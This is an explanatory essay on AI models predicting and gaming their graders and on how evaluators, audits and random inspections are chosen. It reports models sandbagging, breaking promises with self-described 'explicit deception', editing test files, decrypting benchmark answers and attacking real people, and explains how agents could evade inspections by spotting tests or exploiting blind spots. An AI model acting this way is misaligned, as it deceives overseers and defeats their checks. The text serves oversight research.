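A model's scores can't show whether it has learned a habit or is predicting its grader, so researchers have looked for other evidence. There is good evidence that models reason about their graders and growing evidence that they act on this reasoning, but researchers have hardly measured how accurate the models' predictions are. All three matter because reasoning about a grader does no harm unless the model acts on it, and a model that acts on bad predictions will often fail to get the grader's approval.

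### What o3 wrote about its graders

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked what o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote about grading and oversight as its training went on. They call such reasoning metagaming when it concerns things outside the story of the task. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. In one test, the model was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, but decided against it because someone inspecting the conversation would see.

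Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, is one kind of metagaming. A model can also metagame without any view on whether it is being tested, trained or deployed, and it can be wrong about how it is graded.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested versions of o3 from different points in a stretch of training that aimed to make it more capable and came before any safety training. Some of the tests measured alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On these, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though this training included no such tests. On hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. But a second model that searched the chains of thought for metagaming of any kind found an increase on both sets of tasks.

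Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the chains of thought stayed about the same length. Incentives mattered more. In one test, the model was told that scoring above a certain threshold would stop OpenAI from deploying it, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose, and it talked more and more about being evaluated over training. There was no such increase when it was told that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment.

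Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In one test, the model avoided using forbidden code because it thought an inspector might check. In another, the model privately answered a survey that would decide what powers it got later, and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It reasoned about whether a hidden check would catch it if it changed them. Over training, the model reasoned more about oversight in this test, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and they found no sign that the model had taken on a villainous character. A model given an artificial-looking task may reasonably wonder who wrote it and why.

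Later safety training reduced metagaming a great deal in one test, barely in another, and not at all in a third:

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in final o3 | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour in final o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid a consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

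Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success of the log test means the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its metagaming.

Metagaming is much rarer in real use. Using an automatic search and then checking the results by hand, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public traffic. The two figures come from different models, so they aren't comparable. Both are probably low, since they leave out anything the search missed and anything a model didn't write down. Still, they are far below the rates in the tests, which put the model in dilemmas that ordinary users seldom create.

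### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A chain of thought is weak evidence of why a model did something, because the model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or mention the belief and then not act on it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the effect of such beliefs more directly, by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring whether its behaviour changed too.

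The researchers trained the model on made-up documents to give it a belief about what the grader prefers. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because capable models tend to treat a stated preference as a trick. When they tried stating it to GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the way the user wanted.

The experiment used pairs of equally good coding styles, such as single and double quotation marks. For each style, the researchers described an imaginary world in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers it, and others in which users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law prefer it. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained one copy of the model under study on documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and,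 say, OpenAI's leadership prefers double, and a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks.

The documents describe only what each authority likes, never how AI models behave, because a model might simply imitate the behaviour it read about.

The experiment includes a second authority because an earlier version without one failed. In that version, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about EU law requiring a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns of a grader's preference might assume that users share it and adopt it for their sake. It can't reason this way if the documents also say that users want the opposite.

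A summary of the work on OpenAI's research blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines the grader gap. For two styles A and B, it is

grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A and the other authority prefers B − rate of A when the grader prefers B and the other authority prefers A

If the first copy uses single quotation marks 70 percent of the time and the second copy 30 percent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap. Rates close to 0 or 100 percent have little room to move, so to compare tests, the researchers convert each rate p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting.

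They applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same capabilities training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew from the earliest version to the latest, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gap changed much less when the pair was two of these rivals, without the grader. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any authority in the documents.

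The growth was large on short programming problems and on a test about keeping promises. It was smaller on two other tests, and against some rivals it was uncertain or even slightly negative. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect the models recalled the documents less often in those tests.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

The use of quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its coding task without it.

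| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader rewards finishing, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high for the early version and nearly 70 times as high for the late version. A second test, in which the model does badly unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

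The late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not cause this dishonesty. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little, perhaps because the model already expected this. The model became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as caring more about finishing. This is encouraging if developers can grade honesty well, but the model may stay honest only where it expects someone to grade it.

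In one transcript that the researchers hand-picked, the late version noted that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run automatic checks on the code, that keeping its promise would make the code fail them, and that it should therefore make the promise and break it. It called this "explicit deception" before going ahead.

### Does the gap measure what it should?

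The researchers checked their method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the gap pointed to the right authority every time. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader before training. That is plausible, because the training did move the gap towards users. But it also means that a change in the gap is better evidence than its size.

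Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had trained models on coding tasks that rewarded only passing automatic tests, and the models had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems, which developers call reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues measured how these models chose between two ways of writing a list in code, averaging over the three rivals to the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 33 points before the reward-hacking training and 86 points after it. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so the model seems to have learned something more general than that.

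A version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, moved only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently noticed that Kimi was slower to learn to seek reward. It is also less obvious why documents describing OpenAI's grader and leadership would affect a Chinese model.

One objection is that the beliefs are artificial. The documents include a transcript of a staff meeting in which a speaker says OpenAI's chief executive sees double quotation marks as a reflection of the company's core values. Training on millions of words like these could change a model in ways unrelated to graders. The promise test shows some sign of this, since both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient.

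The researchers reply that both copies train on matched documents, so such side effects should largely cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. A quirk in the documents also can't explain why the gap grew, because every version of o3 trained on the same ones. Later versions might have absorbed the documents better, but then the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should have grown too. This defence works well for the trend but less well for the size of any single gap, and the researchers admit they didn't broadly compare the retrained models with the originals on unrelated tasks.

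Another objection is that nobody outside OpenAI has used these versions of o3, which had no safety training and all come from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their results. The final o3 behaved far better in the log test, so safety training evidently changes a lot. But gpt-oss-120b is a released model, and its gap was 33 points before anyone trained it to cheat.

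A sceptic could also say that a model that follows its grader is only following instructions. Developers build graders to express what they want, so a model that is unsure about quotation marks might sensibly treat the grader's preference as the best available evidence of the developer's. The researchers answer that their documents explicitly state that the developer wants the opposite. This answer isn't entirely convincing for quotation marks, because a model might reasonably give more weight to the grader than to an absurd-sounding rule from the company's leadership. The sceptic's objection is weaker for the promise test, where the supervisor asks for a promise, the leadership demands honesty, and the model notes the conflict before it lies.

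A simpler example also counts against the sceptic. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The late version of o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In other variants of this task, it sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said emphatically that nobody wanted it to.

### Do newer models notice tests, and does it matter?

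Other developers have reported similar signs, mostly in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and safety. Højmark and colleagues collect several examples from Anthropic's system cards. In one, an early preview of Claude Mythos gained access to a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

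Anthropic has also looked for grader awareness in its models' internal activity. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a tool that reads this activity found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations for tasks that are easy to exploit and tasks that are hard to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. Anthropic described the changes in behaviour as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders reward.

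Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly as much as American models within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026). The highest figure comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines new models before release. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

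That is a low bar, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's stricter measure for Mythos 5.2 counts the transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggests that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43 percent, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and argues that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test makes the results look too good, while one that treats the situation as a game might behave worse.

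Researchers can test this by making a model more or less aware that it is being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then talked less about being tested and misbehaved more, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. Similar attempts on o3 gave mixed results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that pushing the model towards "evaluation" or towards "deployment" sometimes improved its behaviour and sometimes worsened it, and that in some tests a push in either direction removed the bad behaviour. They conclude that o3 doesn't sort situations neatly into tests and real use.

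An easier method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The work took a couple of days and compared the models on a single task, so peralice calls the result very tentative. But it is what one would expect if Fable 5.2, unlike Fable 5.1, acts on the belief that it is being tested.

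### Cheating by example

A model could also learn to cheat without predicting what a grader will do. An agent that cheats after seeing the overseer accept a teammate's cheat may have inferred that the overseer would accept its cheat too. But it may only have been imitating its teammate, whose example showed that a shortcut existed or made cheating look normal.

Researchers could test whether an agent is predicting the overseer or imitating its teammate by having the overseer reject the teammate's cheat. An agent that was predicting the overseer should then avoid that cheat, while an imitator might use it anyway. Making the overseer harder to predict would do little to stop an imitator, so developers would do better to keep agents from seeing one another's cheats.

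### How accurate are the predictions?

The grader gap shows that a model would follow a forecast of the grader's verdict if it had one. It doesn't show whether models make good forecasts on their own, because the researchers supplied the models' beliefs about the grader and deliberately made them false. Evidence on that question is mixed.

Models sometimes guess correctly how they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks models to find obscure facts on the web, and then decrypted the answers. Other models try to find out more about the grader instead of guessing. According to Højmark and colleagues, when the testing organisation METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that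 revealed information about the hidden tests.

Models can also be badly wrong about whether a situation is real. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its claims that the targets were simulated may therefore have been more of an excuse than a sincere mistake.

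The 96 percent figure for Mythos 5.2 doesn't show that the model can recognise tests either. Every case in that evaluation was a test, so a model that suspected tests everywhere would have been right every time. Researchers would also need to show that the model is less suspicious of real tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that while o3's mentions of alignment tests rose tenfold during training, its ability to tell tests from real use, when someone asked it afterwards, did not improve significantly.

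The closest thing to a direct measurement is Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar decisions in real use, on long tasks where the agent runs into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests, and the difference was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

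Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true objective and telling them a false one both changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. If the models had already known what the test was for, stating the true objective should have changed little. They were apparently acting on guesses about the grader, and the guesses were often wrong.

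This seems to conflict with the experiment on Fable 5.2, where one sentence about a benchmark cut cheating sharply. But that sentence also said the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, which hints at the objective. The models also differ, and Fable 5.2 may be better at working out what a tester wants.

Verdicts are also hard for a model to predict in a safety test, because it may see each scenario only once. In training it can get thousands of scores from the same grader, so its predictions there could be much better. Researchers could measure this by asking a model to predict the verdict on each piece of work before the grader sees it.

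As with judges, raw accuracy would be misleading. Suppose a grader approves 90 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 bad ones. A model that can tell good answers from bad, but knows nothing about the grader, could predict approval for every good answer and rejection for every bad one, and it would be right 80 percent of the time. Gaming depends on predicting which bad answers will pass. If the model picked 30 bad answers at random, about 9 would pass. If it picked the 30 it thought most likely to pass and 24 did, it would have learned to predict the grader's mistakes. None of these studies reports such a figure.

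## Can an AI system or its developer choose who judges it?

A forecast of how different judges will rule is most useful to someone who can choose between them, as the plaintiffs in Amarillo could. A model in training usually can't, because the training program sends each answer to a grader that the developer has picked. An AI agent could choose later if its developer lets it send rejected work to another reviewer or decide which reviewer to ask. Developers have much more choice, because they pick their outside evaluators and decide which test results to publish.

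### Trying again until somebody approves

Suppose a coding agent has written a program with a security flaw, and its company draws a reviewer at random for each submission. The reviewers are competent but hurried, so each has a one in three chance of approving the program. If the agent can resubmit the same program after every rejection, and the reviewers judge independently, the chance that at least one of n reviewers approves it is

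1 − (2/3)ⁿ

The chance that at least one reviewer approves the flawed program is 33 percent after one attempt, 70 percent after three and 87 percent after five. The agent can get this approval by retrying until the step succeeds, without predicting anyone's verdict or even intending to cheat. To bring the chance after five attempts down to 33 percent, the company would need reviewers who each approve the flawed program only 8 percent of the time.

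The company also learns less from an approval. If half of all programs are flawed and reviewers approve sound ones 90 percent of the time, then 27 percent of the programs that pass on a single attempt are flawed. With five attempts, nearly every sound program passes, but 46 percent of the approved programs are flawed, close to the 50 percent expected with no review.

The 87 percent figure holds only if reviewers miss flaws independently of one another. If every reviewer misses the same third of flaws and catches the rest, resubmitting the same program leaves the chance of success at 33 percent. But if the company has only three reviewers and one of them always misses this kind of flaw, an agent that tries each in turn is certain to succeed by the third attempt. An agent that can choose its reviewer and knows which one misses the flaw will succeed on the first attempt.

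Random assignment therefore does little against an agent that can draw another reviewer, just as it did little to stop plaintiffs who could withdraw a suit and refile it. The company could make the first rejection final, but that would throw out a tenth of the sound programs and prevent the agent from fixing real faults, which is much of the purpose of a review. It could instead return revised work to the reviewer who rejected it, or let the agent draw again and count the rejections. A flawed program is about 700 times as likely as a sound one to collect four rejections and then an approval, so the final approval would not mislead anyone who sees the whole record.

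The judges in Alabama had to question lawyers about their motives, but a company can log every submission its agent makes. Outsiders have no such log of what the developer itself submits for evaluation.

### Many private tests, one public score

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the votes between them. AI companies advertise their rankings, so a few points can matter commercially.

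Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests between 243 models. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the one for images. Google had ten private variants in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none. (Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site.)

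Publishing the best of several scores is the same trick as resubmitting a program until someone approves it. Each score depends on the model's quality and on luck in who voted and what they asked, so the highest of many scores tends to overstate the model's quality. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

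LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best result. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

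The two sides disagree more about how large the effect is in practice. LMArena puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new people vote. Singh and colleagues report much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation, with about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten variants in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The simulated variants also differ in real quality, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model, and LMArena considers that a good use of a benchmark.

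But the variant that does best on the site may only suit its voters better. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the site's rankings, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. If it does carry over, new votes won't correct the advantage, because the new voters will have similar tastes.

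They also dispute who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues say that only a few companies had access and that this was not disclosed. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine. Equal access would be fairer to the companies, but luck would still inflate many of the scores readers see on the leaderboard.

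The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's public release. A developer that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release, and nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. These rules should remove most of the luck from a score that has been posted for a while.

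A later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, so readers still can't tell how many other scores the developer discarded.

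### Factories that hired their own auditors

Unlike voters on a website, auditors may gain by favouring a company if that company decides whether to hire them again. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Auditors and factories told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

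Their experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. About half of them went on hiring auditors as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They drew each factory's auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. The other factories reported paying about 24,000.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements.
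- In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the engineers' earned more.

Where factories hired their own auditors, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often only just below it. The reform cut such false reports by 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them. Besides steering factories towards dishonest firms, the old system therefore gave every firm a reason to be lenient, as forum selling does with judges.

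Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The estimate depends partly on a few factories with extreme readings, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap those readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

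The experiment can't show how much of this was due to random assignment, because the factories got all four changes together. There were too few factories to test each change separately. The bonus probably had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but that comparison was not randomised.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor may still invent the readings. If factories still choose their auditors, repeat measurements give only a weak incentive, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Without the repeat measurements, a factory could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. Gujarat had already tried milder safeguards. It certified auditors, threatened to decertify those who filed false reports, and barred firms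 from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row.

### Who hires the auditors of AI companies

AI developers are in much the same position as the factories were before the experiment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies with the most capable models, describes how evaluation worked at the start of 2026. Developers took part voluntarily and negotiated a separate contract with each evaluator, and sometimes nobody disclosed who the evaluator was. Evaluators got their funding from charitable grants and from the developers.

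Access may matter more than money here, because an evaluator that publishes something embarrassing may not get to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this risk could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions even if nobody asks them to. Developers' own policies leave them plenty of discretion over when to use outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise to use external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI's to work with them "when available and feasible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent external evaluators, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

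There is no experiment like Gujarat's on AI evaluators, and the few published cases don't suggest that evaluators simply write what the client wants. In March 2026, a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. But even honest evaluators can miss what the developer doesn't let them examine. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

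Charnock and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators the same continuous access as employees who do similar work, and to let the evaluators decide what they publish. The heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host evaluators with such access. This arrangement should make it harder for a developer to steer an assessment once it has begun, though the developer would still host the evaluators.

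Illinois is the first US state to make audits compulsory. Campaigners had wanted the same in California and New York, but both states dropped the requirement from their laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor must be competent and get all the materials it reasonably needs, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

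The developer still chooses the auditor and is allowed to pay it. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular result, as factories in Gujarat could, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can look for a different auditor the next year.

| | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator's work |
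|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, experiment | A lottery | A central fund | Engineers who repeat 20% of measurements |
| Voluntary AI evaluations | The developer | The developer or charities | No dedicated oversight body |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | State officials can read a redacted report |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. The developer also helps set the standard, because the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, which largely means whether it has followed a safety framework that it wrote itself. A developer with a vague framework will find it easier to pass, whoever the auditor is.

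Recent proposals would reduce the developer's control over the auditor to different degrees. The mildest, *Audit Cards* (2025), offers a checklist of what evaluation reports should disclose, including how the auditors were selected and whether the company has paid them before. Brundage and colleagues go further. They propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for lenient terms, and an official body to inspect the auditors, which could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. They also discuss having auditors paid by insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but say there is too little evidence to recommend any of these. The fund comes closest to what Gujarat tried, although the regulator would still have to assign auditors to companies.

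A lottery would be harder to run for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and all measured the same pollutants in the same way. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most capable models, and many of their organisations specialise. Apollo Research mostly studies deception, for example, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. A draw among all of them could easily pick evaluators without the relevant expertise, and a draw among the few who know the subject might have only two or three candidates.

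Counting rejections would be easier, and Illinois could start with that. Suppose a developer privately sounds out five audit firms before hiring one, and each has a one in three chance of finding its weak safeguards acceptable. The developer then has an 87 percent chance of finding a firm that accepts them, the same as the coding agent's chance of success, and the public sees only the report of the firm it hired. If the developer had to name every firm it had approached or dropped, readers could at least ask the others why they weren't hired.

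## Does drawing overseers or inspections at random help?

When an overseer can't check everything, choosing at random which work to inspect can keep an agent from knowing what will go unchecked. So can choosing the overseer at random, as the researchers did with Gujarat's auditors. Their experiment changed several things at once, but simple mathematics can show the effect of random selection alone.

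### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that an agent gains g if it gets away with a violation and loses L if the overseer catches it, both compared with honest work. The overseer inspects a random share q of the work and catches every violation in that share. A violation then earns the agent (1 − q)g − qL on average, which is zero or less when

q ≥ g/(g + L)

If g is 1 and L is 9, inspecting one item in ten at random is enough. Inspecting every tenth item on a known schedule takes the same amount of work, but leaves the agent free to cheat on the other nine.

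Researchers call this an inspection game and have applied it to arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a more general form of the threshold. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the overseer always inspects, the agent behaves and the inspections start to look like a waste of effort, but if the overseer then stops, the agent cheats.

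Overseers also miss violations in work they inspect. If an inspection catches a violation with probability d, the condition becomes qd ≥ g/(g + L). With the same gain and penalty, an overseer who catches half the violations has to inspect 20 percent of the work instead of 10. If d is only 0.05, even inspecting everything doesn't deter the agent, because each violation still earns it 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average. Deterring it with full inspection would require raising the penalty from 9 to 19.

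The relevant d is the one for the fault the agent would choose. An overseer may catch 90 percent of faults overall and still have a d of zero for faults in its blind spot. In their model of AI testing, Kovařík and colleagues allow for this by letting a misaligned system "pretend", meaning it does whatever serves its own aims without any risk of detection. Such a system never has a reason to comply honestly, however many tests the company runs.

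A lottery also fails if the agent can recognise an inspection in time to behave. In another version of the model, the company's 1,000 tests look exactly like the 10,000 real tasks that follow. The misaligned coding assistant gains only from insecure code in real tasks, but because it can't tell which tasks are real, it has to write insecure code at the same rate in both. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37 percent chance of passing every test. If it passes, it writes about ten insecure programs in real use. If it could recognise the tests, it would behave during them and then write 10,000 insecure programs.

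Partial clues can be nearly as bad. Suppose the assistant often sees something in real use that could never appear in a test. It can write secure code until it sees such a clue, so the company learns nothing from the tests, however many it runs.

A fixed budget of inspections can also help the agent predict when it won't be inspected. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections and the other side can count them. Suppose there is one inspection for ten pieces of work, with the same gain of 1 and penalty of 9. An agent planning a single violation can wait until the inspection has been used and then cheat safely. Even if the inspector times the inspection as well as possible, the agent has a 9 in 19 chance (47 percent) of getting this opportunity, according to the model's formulas. If the overseer instead gives each item an independent one in ten chance of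 inspection, the inspections never run out, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

### Why announce the odds?

An overseer usually does better by announcing the probability of inspection and sticking to it. Suppose the overseer loses 1 unit for each inspection and 20 for each missed violation, while a caught violation does no damage. Without a commitment, the agent can't be expected to comply all the time, because the overseer would then stop inspecting. In equilibrium, the overseer inspects 10 percent of the work and the agent cheats on 5 percent of it. The overseer's average loss per item is 0.1 from inspections and 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 from missed violations, or 1 in total.

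Now suppose the overseer publicly commits to the same 10 percent inspection rate. The agent knows that inspections will continue even if they never find anything, so it has nothing to gain by cheating. If it behaves, the overseer's loss falls from 1 to 0.1 with no extra inspections. Von Stengel credits the idea to the mathematician Michael Maschler, who proposed it in 1966. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel" or another device with odds that others can verify, so the agent knows how likely an inspection is but not whether one will happen.

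Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. Committing to a fixed action can guarantee a loss, as it does for a player who has to announce "rock" in rock, paper, scissors. But committing to a random mix never leaves the leader worse off than in the game without commitment (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010, *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*).

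Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007. The computer scientist Milind Tambe explained in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that the airport had six inbound roads and eight terminals, but too few officers and dog teams to cover them all at once. ARMOR chose the times and places of checkpoints and dog patrols at random, on the assumption that an attacker would study the pattern first. By January 2009, officers at its checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles.

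The program guards some targets more often than others. In one example from Jain and colleagues, an attacker gains 30 from hitting an unguarded target and loses 10 if it is guarded. By the inspection formula, police must guard that target 75 percent of the time to deter the attack. If another target is worth only 5 to the same attacker, guarding it a third of the time is enough. A developer with limited time for code review could likewise check the code that handles passwords more often than the code that draws icons. The developer should also let a computer make the random draw, because people fall into patterns when they try to produce random schedules.

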